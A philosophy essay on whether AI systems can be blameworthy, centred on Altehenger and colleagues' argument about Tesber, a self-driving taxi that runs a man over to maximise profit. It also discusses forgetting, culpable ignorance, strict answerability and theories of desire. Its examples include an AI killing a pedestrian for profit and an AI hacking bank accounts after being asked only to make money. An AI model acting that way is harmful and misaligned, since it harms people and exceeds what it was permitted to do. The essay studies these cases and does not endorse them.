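Altehenger and colleagues choose the desire-based account to avoid claiming that AI systems have emotions or make normative judgments. They add that if some systems do, the rival accounts would also imply that AI systems can be blameworthy. They acknowledge that the desire-based account is controversial and that they can't fully defend it. The fact that it requires less of a machine than its rivals do is not evidence that it is true. Someone who thinks that caring always involves feeling could grant that AI systems have desires and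 still insist that they lack good will only because, like a stone, they can't care about anything.

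## Whether responsibility for harm always requires a lack of good will

As Babila's case suggested, someone can be responsible for a harm without lacking good will, because ill will can be enough. Arpaly and Schroeder describe Victor, a professor who doesn't know he is prejudiced against students who wear baseball caps backwards, and gives one of them an unfair mark. As Montminy points out in *Defending the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility* (2021), Victor's good will towards the student may well be stronger than his ill will. If he noticed what he had done, he would change the mark at once.

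People who tie responsibility to good will therefore need the slightly wider claim that someone is responsible for a harm only if it expressed a bad quality of will, meaning either ill will or too little good will. Refuting it would require a case in which someone is responsible for a harm although nothing was wrong with their will.

### Accidents and innocent mistakes

Suppose a care robot in a nursing home aims to relieve a patient's pain. A sensor misreads how much painkiller is already in her blood, so the robot gives her another dose, and she dies. Suppose also that the robot has aims in whatever sense blame requires.

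A quality-of-will theorist would say the robot is not to blame. It gave the injection to help her, and doing so showed no indifference to her life. We judge people the same way. In an example of Neil Levy's that Montminy discusses, a grandfather gives a girl called Betty peanut butter at lunch. Nobody has told him she is allergic, and he has no reason to suspect it. She ends up in the emergency room, but he has done nothing we could hold against him.

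Most opponents would agree that the grandfather is excused, though some give a different reason. Levy thinks he lacked control over the allergic reaction, so we can excuse him without mentioning his ignorance separately. Montminy replies that the grandfather gave Betty peanut butter freely and on purpose, and that doing so was wrong. But he didn't know that it was wrong or that it would hurt her. Similarly, the robot could have perfect control over the syringe and still have an excuse.

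Whether the excuse holds depends on why the robot didn't know. Suppose it had a second sensor but skipped the check to save a few seconds. Montminy thinks quality-of-will theorists can say that an agent should have known better if it would have known better if it had cared as much as it should. A robot that gave more weight to the patient's life might have used the second sensor and found the error. But if no amount of concern would have revealed the fault, the robot is in the same position as the grandfather.

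### When ignorance is no excuse

Philosophers call ignorance culpable when the person is to blame for being ignorant. *In Defense of Moderation* (Goodrich 2023) describes a lifeguard, Anne, who pulls a drowning baby out of a pool and gives it standard CPR. The baby dies, but would have lived if Anne had used the procedure for infants. She doesn't know that procedure because she left her training early for a smoke, knowing she might miss something important.

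Anne may have cared desperately at the poolside whether the baby lived. If she is to blame for the death, it is because she walked out of the class for a cigarette. Her blameworthiness is called derivative because it comes from something she did earlier. A quality-of-will theorist can accept this by saying that Anne showed too little concern for future swimmers when she walked out, since the bad will can come years before the harm.

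Tracing blame backwards in this way will often lead to someone other than the machine. If a care robot lacks information about doses for infants, it didn't neglect to learn it. Someone else decided what to include in its training, and is at fault if they decided carelessly.

Tracing also creates a problem for blame in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) sets out an argument that Michael Zimmerman first gave in 1997. If ignorance excuses, Anne is to blame for leaving early only if she knew that she shouldn't. If she didn't know, we can blame her only if she is also to blame for that ignorance, which requires a still earlier lapse, and the same question arises about that lapse. The series can end only with an act that someone consciously believed was wrong, all things considered. Ignorant wrongdoing probably seldom begins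 with such an act, so most of our blame for it would be a mistake.

Most philosophers conclude that the argument is wrong somewhere. Quality-of-will theorists think it wrongly assumes that a blameworthy person must believe she is doing wrong. An ancient slaveholder who beats a slave shows how little the slave's interests matter to him, even if he has never asked himself whether slavery is permissible. These theorists still usually require him to know the plain facts, such as that he is hitting someone.

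William FitzPatrick ends the series with bad habits of mind. His example is a ruthless businessman who thinks his methods are merely aggressive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, FitzPatrick holds that the man is to blame for this mistake if something like arrogance or laziness kept him from correcting it and we could reasonably have expected him to do better. Intellectual laziness is not obviously the same as indifference to people, so he might be responsible without lacking good will. In practice the two are hard to distinguish, because people usually take trouble over things they care about.

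Philosophers also disagree about whether to blame people who know the facts but are wrong about morality. Miller's *Can Morally Ignorant Agents Care Enough?* describes two camps. Those who think we can blame people only for what we could reasonably have expected them to avoid often accept moral ignorance as an excuse. Quality-of-will theorists are doubtful, and some argue that moral ignorance never excuses, because it always reflects too little care.

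### The dog in the hot car

Unlike Anne's case, George Sher's story of Alessandra includes no earlier act that we can point to. Alessandra goes to collect her children from school on a very hot day and leaves the family dog in the back of the van, as she usually does, because collecting them never takes long. This time she spends several hours sorting out trouble at the school over some misbehaviour and a badly chosen punishment. She forgets the dog and later finds it unconscious from the heat.

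Most readers think Alessandra is to blame. But nothing in the story suggests that she doesn't care about the dog, and leaving it for a few minutes does not seem wrong. If she is responsible anyway, her case is evidence against the claim that responsibility for harm always requires a lack of good will.

One reply is that forgetting can reveal a lack of care. Angela Smith argued in 2005 that someone who forgets a friend's birthday may show that he cares less about the friend than he should. Indifference can keep things from coming to mind, as with the couple and the dust. On this reading, whether Alessandra is to blame depends on whether she forgot the dog because she cared too little about it, which the story leaves open. Matthew Talbert, whom Montminy quotes, says that blame might be apt if her forgetting came from faulty concern for the dog's welfare, and that otherwise he can't see what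 there would be to take moral offence at.

Even a lack of concern wouldn't always be enough to make someone blameworthy. Montminy changes the story so that Alessandra meets one extremely stressful event after another at the school, including a fight between parents and talk of a bomb threat. If these events would have made anybody forget the dog, she is not to blame, however little she cares about it. She is to blame only if she would have remembered the dog had she cared more.

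Sher (2009) and Randolph Clarke (2014) instead think Alessandra is to blame in the original story because she could and should have remembered the dog. She had all the evidence she needed and a normal memory, and the trouble at the school was distracting but not overwhelming. Her forgetting fell below the standard set by her own abilities. On their view, we can blame her without first finding out how much she cares.

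One objection is that people can't simply decide to remember something, so it seems harsh to blame Alessandra for a thought that didn't come to her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sher responds by giving up the requirement that people control what they are responsible for. Clarke keeps the requirement, and says that we can judge a lapse of memory to be faulty without supposing that anyone has an obligation to remember.

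Hatcher (2022), in *Blameworthiness, Control, and Consciousness*, looks for something Alessandra did, or failed to do, while she still had the dog in mind. When she shut the car door, she was conscious that the day was hot and that the dog was inside. These were reasons to organise her attention so that she would let the dog out soon, but she didn't, either then or shortly afterwards. Hatcher suggests blaming her for that. But Alessandra presumably took no more care on the other hot days, when the children came out on time. Either she was equally at fault on those days, which is possible but sounds severe, or the fault lies in what happened after she went inside.

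Hatcher also doubts that forgetting out of indifference deserves blame in its own right. Suppose a malicious neuroscientist makes someone indifferent to his friends, so it no longer occurs to him to check their plans. If we don't blame the victim for the indifference, Hatcher argues, we shouldn't blame him for the forgetting it causes. Smith's defenders could answer that ordinary indifference has no such history, but they would then have to explain why the history matters.

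Perhaps our reaction to Alessandra is unreliable. Levy and Talbert both suspect that people see how badly things turned out, infer that she can't have cared enough, and then blame her for not caring. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2019 study by Murray and colleagues in which ordinary people's judgments about cases of forgetting depended most on whether the person had a proper opportunity to remember, and less on how much concern the person showed. This counts against Levy and Talbert's explanation of the reaction, though it can't show that the reaction is correct.

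Two Alessandras with equally good memories might both forget the dog, one even though she adores it and the other because she finds it a nuisance. Smith's reading gives us grounds to blame only the second, while Sher and Clarke would blame both. It would be unjust to call the first Alessandra callous, whatever happened to the dog. Yet her children could reasonably be angry with her, and she would probably feel guilty and think she ought to.

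So the two readings may partly answer different questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that quality-of-will theorists rely on ideas that belong to attributability, while most of their opponents rely on ideas that belong to accountability, such as whether someone had a fair chance to avoid doing wrong. If so, attributability does require a bad quality of will, but the first Alessandra is a serious counterexample to the claim that accountability requires it too.

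Sher and Clarke's approach may not make machines easier to blame, even though a machine can perform below its usual standard. A hospital robot that normally raises the alarm when a patient falls might fail to do so one night when it has too many other tasks. But the abilities Clarke has in mind include noticing features of one's situation and appreciating their significance for what one ought to do. If the robot cannot appreciate how a patient's fall bears on what it ought to do, it has performed badly in the way a clock does when it loses ten minutes, and it is hard to see why this would justify anger.

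### The lorry driver

Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Williams used the case to describe agent-regret, the painful feeling of someone who wishes that his own actions had not contributed to such an outcome. A passenger in the cab might be equally horrified, but she wouldn't feel agent-regret, because she didn't hit anyone.

On a quality-of-will theory, the driver is not to blame. His driving expressed neither malice nor indifference, and more concern for children would not have saved this child. David Shoemaker says the driver is not even answerable for the death, since answerability depends on the quality of an agent's judgment. The driver sees no merit in hitting pedestrians, and looking back over his decisions gives him no reason to decide differently next time.

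Kiener disagrees in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), where he defends what he calls strict moral answerability. On this account, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had a prior obligation to guard against harm of that type. The word "strict" comes from law and means that she need not have been at fault. Everyone who drives has an obligation to guard against hitting people, and this driver hit someone, so the child's parents are entitled to demand an answer from him.

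The driver might answer briefly that he did his best and that what went wrong was beyond his control. Kiener thinks that, besides informing the parents, the driver assures them that he meant no harm and takes their loss seriously. They are entitled to hear this from him even if they already know from the police that he drove carefully.

Kiener supports this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's view that a reason persists when we fail to act on it. If you had reason to take your children to the beach today and couldn't, you now have reason to take them tomorrow, or at least to apologise. The driver took every precaution so that nobody would get hurt, but somebody did. He can no longer prevent that, so he should do the next best thing. If he called the death mere bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would disrespect the family. Kiener claims only that this is the best explanation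 of what the driver owes, not that the argument is conclusive.

A quality-of-will theorist can accept nearly all of this. If the driver shrugs and walks away, we will blame him for the shrug, because it shows how little the child's death matters to him. The shrug reveals a lack of good will after the accident, which isn't evidence that he lacked it before. The driver may also have a duty to explain and apologise, but people often owe something for events that were not their fault. If your tree falls on a neighbour's fence in a freak storm, you should probably help to clear it away, though it would be odd for the neighbour to blame you for the damage.

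Kiener understands responsibility as answerability, and he does not say that the driver is blameworthy. He allows that a driver who shows that he took due care can avoid blame. The remaining disagreement is about whether the duty to answer for harm is a form of moral responsibility or just one of the duties that causing harm can create. The duty matters more to the parents than what it is called. But anyone who says that responsibility *always* requires a bad will has to deny that this duty is a form of responsibility, and this starts to look like a decision about how to use a word.

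Answerability in the more usual sense does not require a bad will either. On Smith's account, an agent is answerable for what reflects her judgment about reasons, even if that judgment is excellent. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient's life causes serious harm on purpose. The patient can ask her to justify it, and she can answer that he would otherwise have died.

### Responsibility without fault when machines cause harm

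If a self-driving lorry had hit the child, there would be no driver to ask, but Kiener thinks there would be a great many others. In one of his examples, Carol has designed a car's software to speed up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up and skids off the road. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone.

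Carol and Dan both contributed to the crash, and each had an obligation to guard against accidents, so both are answerable. The same holds for the testers, regulators, interface designers and safety consultants, if they contributed too. How much someone contributed may affect how pressing her duty to answer is, but not whether she has one. Kiener concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility where others see a gap. This abundance is also a problem, because in practice we can't call everyone to account, and picking out a few people would be arbitrary. Kiener places the obligations on the people who develop and use the system, and doesn't suggest that the car owes anyone an answer.

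In 2016 Luciano Floridi considered actions that come from a network of agents, some of which may be AI systems. As Altehenger and colleagues summarise his argument, we can attribute responsibility to every agent in the network, including any AI systems, in a sense that he calls faultless and that resembles strict liability. This kind of responsibility clearly doesn't depend on good will, so we learn little from it about any agent except that it took part. If a hospital, a software firm and a dosing robot are all faultlessly responsible for a patient's death, we still don't know whether any of them did something wrong.

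Altehenger and colleagues read Tigard as arguing that AI systems can be blameworthy in the answerability sense. Tigard asks which of our practices of holding one another responsible we could also direct at machines, without trying to show that machines are the same kind of agents as people. Sanctions are one possibility, and they might help shape a system's later behavior. He expects them to work less well on a system that surpasses humans in general intelligence, and he admits that this sort of responsibility will differ from the robust kind we ascribe to people.

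The proposal does not require a bad will, because it concerns what we can usefully do with the machine rather than what the machine is like. It is therefore open to the objection to Schlick's view of blame, that a response can improve behaviour without being fitting. Tigard knows that some philosophers will find this kind of account unsatisfying. He also points out that we fine corporations, although they hardly seem able to respond as a guilty person would. The comparison is only partly helpful, because a fine costs the company's owners money and gives its managers a reason to be careful, whereas a robot has no money, so its owner would have to pay.

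*Should Care Robots Answer?* takes an intermediate position. Kropf accepts that care robots are not moral agents in the way humans are, but thinks it can still be appropriate to demand explanations in the settings where they work. He divides answerability into a subjective side, the actor's own reasons and justifications, and an objective side that includes comprehensibility. The robot with the faulty sensor might do well on the objective side if its records showed the false reading and the dose that followed. It is harder to say whether the robot had reasons of its own, which the subjective side concerns.

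According to Universität Graz's *Kropf, Spöck und Werner* (2026), a recent article on role responsibility argues that care robots are suitable targets of "thin blame" and that this doesn't imply they are moral agents. If thin blame is only the judgment that a robot failed in its role, it doesn't require a lack of good will. It would also be much weaker than the blame we ordinarily direct at a nurse.

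Some areas of law have long imposed liability without requiring a bad will. Kiener notes that strict liability can lead to a conviction as well as an order to pay compensation. Negligence is different because it involves a failure to take proper care. Tigard notes that Helen Nissenbaum recommended strict liability and producer responsibility for computing in the 1990s, as part of a plan to restore accountability where computers had weakened it. This kind of liability falls on people and companies, who can pay compensation and change how they build their products.

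Someone who thinks that *blame* requires a bad will can therefore accept strict answerability, faultless responsibility and strict liability, and say that each leaves a duty to explain, repair or pay. This reply works well for the lorry driver and for Carol and Dan, whom nobody wants to blame. It doesn't work for the version of Alessandra who adores her dog, because she seems both to owe the vet's bill and to deserve some blame. The table shows what each sense of responsibility requires.

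| Sense of responsibility | Does it require a lack of good will? | What else does it require? |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability, for blame | Yes, or ill will | Conduct that expresses this quality of will |
| Answerability | No | Conduct that reflects the agent's judgment about reasons |
| Accountability | Disputed; forgetting is the main counterexample | On many accounts, the ability and a fair chance to do better |
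| Strict moral answerability | No | Causing or contributing to a harm that one had an obligation to guard against |
| Faultless responsibility | No | Being part of the network of agents that produced the harm |
| Strict legal liability | No | An act that the law covers, and a person or company that a court can hold liable |

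## The argument that a self-driving taxi can lack good will

For an agent to be blameworthy in the attributability sense, its conduct has to express ill will or too little good will. Altehenger and colleagues argue that the conduct of an AI system can do this. They have in mind systems that already exist or very probably will soon, not the humanlike robots of science fiction. These systems move about, process information about their surroundings and learn to do things that nobody directly programmed them to do. Other philosophers, including Christian List, had already used a comparison with group agents, such as companies, to argue that AI systems can be responsible. Altehenger and colleagues start instead from an example involving two taxis on a dark road.

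### Travis and Tesber

Travis drives an SUV taxi, and his main goal at work is to make as much money as possible. He has learned that he earns the most by driving as fast as he can. Keeping to the traffic rules usually helps, but breaking them can be quicker when nobody is watching. One night, in a long, narrow lane, he sees a man lying in the road. He can't drive around the man, and stopping or turning back would delay him significantly. It is dark and his passengers are deep in conversation, so nobody will find out. Travis runs the man over.

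Tesber is a self-driving SUV taxi with the same main goal and has learned the same things about speed and traffic rules. It monitors its passengers as well as the road. In the same lane, on the same kind of night, it detects a man lying in the road, infers that running him over is the most efficient way to maximise profit, and runs him over.

Almost everyone would readily call Travis ruthless. Altehenger and colleagues assume that he is blameworthy because he is indifferent to moral considerations, and Tesber seems to be just as indifferent. Someone who blames only Travis must therefore either reject this assumption or find a relevant difference between him and the taxi. Altehenger and colleagues mostly address the suggestion that "indifferent" is literally true of Travis but only a metaphor when applied to Tesber.

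Travis is indifferent, but he is also an adult who knows what it is to be killed and what the man's family will go through. We are certain that he is to blame, but we can't tell from that alone which of these facts our certainty depends on. So we can't conclude from the comparison by itself that indifference is enough for blame. To support that conclusion, Altehenger and colleagues need a general theory of blame, which they take from Arpaly and Schroeder.

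### Arpaly and Schroeder's condition

In Altehenger and colleagues' formulation, an agent is blameworthy for behaviour if an intrinsic desire for something wrong or bad, or the lack of an intrinsic desire for something right or good, explains the behaviour by rationalizing it.

To rationalize behaviour, in this sense, is to show why it made sense given what the agent wanted. Arpaly and Schroeder think behaviour makes sense, roughly, when it maximises the expected satisfaction of the agent's intrinsic desires. The agent doesn't have to deliberate. According to the review of *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they argue that acting for a reason can't always involve deliberation, because deliberation is itself an action and would need further deliberation. The reviewer finds this argument somewhat inconclusive. If it is right, though, it doesn't matter whether anything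 in Tesber's software resembles deliberation.

A desire for the right can be complete or partial. If act utilitarianism is true, the right act is always the one that produces the most happiness, so to desire the complete right is to desire to maximise happiness. A desire for the partial right is a desire for something we have some moral reason to do, such as relieving suffering, telling the truth or not killing people, even if other reasons can outweigh that reason. The only thing Tesber wants for its own sake on the road is profit, so it lacks the desire for the complete right on any plausible moral theory, and it also lacks the desire to avoid killing people. Altehenger and colleagues therefore don't need to say which moral theory is true.

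The condition also requires the agent to think of the right or good in the correct way. A taxi with an intrinsic desire never to hit anything warm would stop for the man, but this would show no good will towards him, because the taxi would stop just as readily for a sack of warm compost.

Altehenger and colleagues apply the same account to other machines. A healthcare robot that acts from an intrinsic desire to relieve suffering shows partial good will. A combat drone whose only intrinsic desire in battle is to kill people, whether or not they are liable to be killed, shows ill will. Tesber shows no ill will toward the man in the lane, and an empty road would have satisfied its desires equally well.

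Altehenger and colleagues call their version of the condition slightly simplified, but it is also broader than the original in one respect. It applies to behaviour in general, while Arpaly and Schroeder wrote about blame for wrong actions. Taken literally, the simplified version seems to imply that a man who eats his whole lunch because he has no desire to distribute goods equally is blameworthy for eating it.

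Putting the word "wrong" back would solve this problem but raise another, which Altehenger and colleagues don't discuss. They say Travis plausibly had a moral obligation to stop and help, but they don't say the same of Tesber, and some people would doubt that a car can have obligations at all. If it can't, perhaps nothing Tesber does is wrong in the sense the original condition requires, however terrible the result. A defender could answer that an action is wrong whenever the moral reasons against it are strong enough, whoever or whatever performs it. The argument seems to need this answer, which is a substantial claim about ethics.

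### The argument in seven steps

With the condition in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. If the lack of an intrinsic desire for the right or good explains an agent's behaviour by rationalizing it, the agent is blameworthy for that behaviour in the attributability sense.
2. Tesber has intrinsic desires, such as the desire to maximise profit.
3. Tesber has no intrinsic desire to avoid killing people, which would be a desire for the partial right.
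4. The lack of something explains an event only if there are nearby possible worlds in which the missing thing is present and makes a difference.
5. In some nearby possible worlds, Tesber does have this desire, and there it spares the man.
6. So the lack of this desire explains why Tesber ran the man over.
7. So Tesber is blameworthy for running the man over.

Step 2 distinguishes Tesber from the falling stone, which also has no desire to avoid killing people. Altehenger and colleagues support this step by going through the main theories of desire. Babic and Johnson-King think resentment towards an algorithm can be fitting, but they hold that Arpaly and Schroeder's account doesn't apply to the decision-making algorithms they study. Altehenger and colleagues respond that they are writing about full AI systems, to which they think the account does apply.

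### A taxi that cares a little

In the story, profit is Tesber's main goal, but in the argument it is Tesber's only intrinsic desire on the road. A taxi that cared mostly about profit and a little about people would fit the first description but not the second.

Suppose driving on is worth 20 to the taxi and stopping is worth 5, counting only profit. Let *w* be the weight of its concern for the man's life, which we add to the value of stopping. The taxi stops only if

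5 + *w* > 20, or in other words *w* > 15.

If *w* is 0, the case matches the argument's description of Tesber, and the taxi drives on. If *w* is 10, stopping is worth 15 in total, which is still less than 20, so the man still dies. But in this case the taxi does have an intrinsic desire to avoid killing people, which its desire for profit outweighs.

In a footnote, Altehenger and colleagues ask us to read every claim about a missing desire as a claim about a missing *sufficiently strong* desire. Otherwise, step 3 would be false of a taxi that cared about human life even to a degree of 0.01, and the argument wouldn't apply to it. At *w* = 10, the taxi has some concern for life but not enough to make it stop, much as Mary cared about her friend but not enough to go to the post office. Arpaly and Schroeder's original condition also allows for degrees, since an agent is blameworthy to the extent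 that an action manifests the lack. The taxi at 10 falls short by 5 and the taxi at 0 by 15, so the first is presumably somewhat less to blame.

"Sufficiently strong" is harder to define. If it means strong enough to change what the taxi does, the threshold is 15. But we can't draw any moral conclusion from this number until we know what the units are, because the taxi would behave the same way if we multiplied all the values by ten.

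So suppose each unit is one euro of profit. A taxi with *w* = 10 would kill someone to save eleven euros, which is appalling. A taxi with *w* = 16 stops tonight because stopping costs only fifteen euros, but it would drive on if stopping cost seventeen. Its concern for human life is almost as weak as that of the taxi that killed the man, yet it has done nothing tonight for which we could blame it.

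Now suppose each unit of weight is one human life. An ambulance driver is carrying blood to a hospital, where fifteen more patients will die if she stops. She gives the man in the road a weight of 1, the same as each patient, and drives on. Running him over may still be wrong, but it doesn't show that she was indifferent to him. So a weight of 1 can be enough concern in one case even though a weight of 16 is far too little in another. We want to know how an agent weighs a life against other things, compared with how it should.

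If the taxi isn't sure that the shape ahead is a man, we should multiply *w* by the probability it assigns to that. Suppose a taxi values a life at a million euros but puts the chance that the shape is a man at one in 100,000. Its concern then adds ten euros to the value of stopping, so it drives on, just like the taxi that was certain it saw a man and valued his life at ten euros. But the taxi with the high valuation was mistaken about what was ahead, and its mistake may be an excuse.

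A formal theory can distinguish these two sources of the same behaviour. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern, 2018) defines an agent's degree of blameworthiness relative to a set of probabilities and a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. But a utility function represents only how much an agent values a life, so to conclude that the agent lacks good will, we also need a view about how much the agent ought to value it.

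### Rain, aliens and nearby worlds

Tesber had no desire to avoid killing people, and it would have stopped if it had had a strong enough one. Arpaly and Schroeder show that this isn't enough to establish that its lack of concern explains the man's death. Suppose a farmer's crops fail. They would have survived if aliens had brought eternal life to every creature on Earth, but nobody would explain the bad harvest by the aliens' failure to come. It does make sense to say that the crops failed because no rain came.

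Arpaly and Schroeder explain the difference using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. A world is nearby if it is very similar to the actual one. It could easily have rained, so there are nearby worlds with rain and healthy crops, but none in which aliens hand out eternal life. Altehenger and colleagues note that the philosopher James Woodward has a similar requirement, on which one person's failure to give another a drug causes a death only if giving it was a serious possibility.

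Altehenger and colleagues think Tesber could easily have wanted to avoid killing people. If its general design was flexible enough, a programmer might easily have given it this desire, or it could have acquired it by learning in the right environment. They find it highly plausible that Tesber would then have stopped or turned around, and they conclude that the lack of this desire explains what Tesber did.

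This is probably the weakest step in the argument. Altehenger and colleagues don't discuss the objections that follow, and other philosophers don't seem to have published anything about it.

As Altehenger and colleagues acknowledge, nearness is only a necessary condition for this kind of explanation, so meeting it doesn't establish that the missing desire explains anything. Tesber's designers could just as easily have given it an intrinsic desire to keep its bumper clean, and it would then have stopped if that desire was strong enough. If nearness were sufficient, the lack of a desire for a clean bumper would also explain the man's death.

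One could accept this, since events have many explanations and only some matter morally. But most of us would still single out the missing concern for human life, probably because we think it *should* have been there. If a houseplant dies while you are on holiday, you blame the friend who promised to water it, although any of the neighbours could have done so. And if Tesber should have had a desire to avoid killing people, its designers are the obvious candidates for having failed to provide it. Tesber may still be blameworthy, but the missing desire looks at least as much like evidence against the designers as against Tesber.

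### Taxis that are hard to retrain

Nearness also seems to depend on how easily someone could have changed the system. In a hypothetical case, Tesber has a twin with the same goal and sensors, and both taxis run a man over for the same reason. Engineers can change Tesber's goals in an afternoon, but the twin's are fixed in a chip that nobody can alter.

Altehenger and colleagues could reply that the twin's makers might easily have chosen different goals before they made the chip. But suppose they couldn't have, because the only known way of building such a taxi always produces this indifference to human life, and engineers have tried for years to remove it without success. The worlds in which the twin cares about people would then be remote. On the nearness test, only Tesber could be blameworthy, even though it and its twin gave the man's life exactly the same weight.

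The test is pass or fail, so a taxi that takes slightly longer to retrain isn't necessarily any less blameworthy. But the test implies that if we keep making the system harder to change, at some point it stops being blameworthy. This seems backwards. Being incurable doesn't make the twin's ruthlessness any milder, and a manufacturer shouldn't be able to make its cars blameless by making them harder to correct.

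The same difficulty arises for people. Suppose stopping for the man requires concern with a weight above 15, and one driver's concern for him has a weight of 14 while another's is 0. There are plainly nearby worlds in which the first driver cares enough to stop, since a little more sleep or a slightly kinder upbringing would have sufficed. It is much less clear that there are any for the second, who would have had to be a very different person. So the test could allow us to blame the driver who nearly stopped while exempting the one who never thought of stopping.

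Psychopaths raise a related problem. Travis might be one, and Altehenger and colleagues respond to this worry by citing philosophers who hold that psychopaths can be blameworthy in the attributability sense. But if a psychopath's lack of concern has deep biological causes, so that he could not easily have cared about anyone, it would fail the nearness test, and the argument that applies to Tesber would not apply to him. If Travis were such a psychopath, he would be harder to blame than Tesber, which would be strange.

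Perhaps we should apply the nearness test to what the agent's kind is capable of rather than to the individual. Human beings can generally care about others, and engineers can build at least some taxis that avoid killing people, so the psychopath and perhaps even the twin would pass. But toddlers would also pass, because they are human beings, and Altehenger and colleagues use the test precisely to exclude them.

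A more promising repair is to judge an agent, roughly, by what actually led to the action rather than by what would have happened in other worlds. Philosophers call this the actual-sequence approach, and Gunnemyr and Touborg combine it with the idea of quality of will. Applied to Tesber, it would let us say that the taxi registered a man in the road and gave his life no weight against a small loss of profit. The same is true of the twin, and of Travis whether or not he is a psychopath. This looks like a better reason to call all three ruthless than a claim about how easily they could have been different. The problem is that the same also seems to be true of a cat with a mouse.

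### Toddlers, dogs and rattlesnakes

Altehenger and colleagues consider the worry that their account makes too many creatures blameworthy. Small children, dogs, pigs and rattlesnakes all seem to want things for their own sake and to lack desires for the right or good. If that is enough for blame, then young children and many animals are often blameworthy.

Their main reply is that biology limits what a toddler or a dog can want, so there is no nearby possible world in which either acquires a desire as sophisticated as an intrinsic desire to avoid killing people. The lack of that desire therefore doesn't explain how a toddler or a dog behaves. In their view, there is no such limit, in principle, on what an AI system can want.

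This reply may work for the desire to avoid killing people, but it works less well for simpler moral desires, such as the desire to relieve suffering, which is one of Arpaly and Schroeder's examples of a desire for the partial right. Many two-year-olds will bring a toy to a crying sister. So when a boy of that age bites his sister, there may well be a nearby world in which he doesn't want her to be hurt and doesn't bite her. He might even have felt that way an hour earlier. On the nearness test, his lack of concern could then explain the bite, and he would be blameworthy after all.

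One could object that a two-year-old doesn't think of suffering in the correct way, as the condition requires, but the same question arises about the taxi. A programmer can make a taxi avoid every shape that its cameras classify as human. Such a taxi might want to avoid *killing people*, or it might want only to avoid shapes of a certain sort, like the taxi that steered clear of warm objects. If it wants only to avoid shapes, the nearby worlds contain a safer Tesber but not one with good will.

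Altehenger and colleagues also argue that even if toddlers and some animals do turn out to be blameworthy, this is less troubling than it sounds, because attributability doesn't justify punishment or other adverse treatment. They accept that the result would be implausible if, as Smith and Talbert believe, anyone who is responsible in the attributability sense is responsible in every sense. This is one reason they treat attributability as just one kind of responsibility.

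Few parents would object if someone called a toddler's bite mean, but the rattlesnake is more of a problem. If attributability covers snakes, it is easier to believe that it covers taxis, though less clear why it matters. Altehenger and colleagues want to show that Tesber is blameworthy in an important and everyday sense, but in everyday life people usually think that being a snake is reason enough not to be blamed.

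### Whether the conclusion is too strange

Many people will find it hard to believe that a taxi can be blameworthy, and some may think that any theory that implies this must be false. Altehenger and colleagues reply that even these readers can use the argument as a *reductio ad absurdum*, a proof that some assumption is false because it leads to something absurd. It would then show that we have to give up either the desire-based account of blame or some very influential theories of desire.

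That is a fair point about the value of the argument, but it leaves out a sceptic's most likely option, which is to keep Arpaly and Schroeder's account, agree that Tesber has desires, and deny that its lack of a desire to avoid killing people explains what it did. Since the case for that explanation is incomplete, anyone who is sure that the conclusion is absurd has good reason to reject the explanation rather than either theory.

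They also reply that the conclusion isn't so strange, because it concerns only attributability, which makes disapproval of Tesber fitting but doesn't call for anger or punishment. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, argue separately that blaming a machine in this way has a point.

Ordinary opinion may support their view. In an experiment reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), people read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts after a user had asked it only to make money. On average, they gave the system a blame rating of 78.4 and the user a rating of 45. But the participants may have been rating something other than attributability, and they could also have been mistaken.

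Even the modest conclusion has opponents. Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, argues that we are right to take Strawson's objective attitude towards AI systems, for attributability as well as for answerability and accountability. Someone who agrees could accept every fact in the story, including that Tesber put a few minutes' profit above a man's life. They would want the taxi off the road at once, as they would a car with failing brakes, but they would call only whoever told it to maximise profit "ruthless".

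## Whether AI systems have desires

Tesber, the self-driving taxi, can be indifferent in the way that makes people blameworthy only if it really wants profit. If it "wants" profit only figuratively, as water "wants" to run downhill, it is no more to blame than a falling stone. Altehenger and colleagues try to show that the taxi literally wants profit by applying four theories of desire to it. They claim only that it has a mind in a minimal sense, since a system might have desires without emotions, speech or self-awareness.

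### Dispositions to act

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that a desire is a disposition to act. On this theory, Nora wants tea if she is disposed to do whatever she believes will get her some. The definition has to include belief because people are disposed to do many things they don't want to do, such as stutter. Similarly, a car that pulls to the left because its steering is worn has no desire to go left.

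Tesber seems to pass this test. It speeds when that is profitable and obeys the rules when that is profitable, and this tendency doesn't rest on any deeper one, so its desire for profit would be intrinsic. One might object that the taxi has no beliefs, because a real belief has to play a part in producing what someone says. Altehenger and colleagues reply that this requirement would also deny beliefs to infants, most animals and people who have lost their speech. They think any theory broad enough to include these will also include Tesber, or a system much like it. That doesn't quite follow, since a theory could be based on things that infants and dogs share but a taxi lacks, such as bodily needs.

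Some learning systems store a learned score for each action in each situation and take the action with the highest score, without working out what it will lead to. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that even these systems can have intentions. This argument isn't needed for Tesber, because in the story Tesber infers that running the man over is the most efficient option.

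The theory also faces counterexamples involving people. Dennis Stampe imagined a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double-fault, and who gets so nervous that he serves that way. He is disposed to do what he believes will bring about a double fault, but he doesn't want to double-fault.

### States with the function of causing action

Some philosophers therefore say that a desire is a state whose *function* is to cause suitable actions. The tennis player's belief makes him double-fault, but that isn't its function. In animals, functions come from evolution or learning. Tesber did not evolve, but Altehenger and colleagues argue that learning or deliberate design can also give a state its function. If neither could, even an android that processed information and behaved exactly as we do would have no desires, which they find unacceptable.

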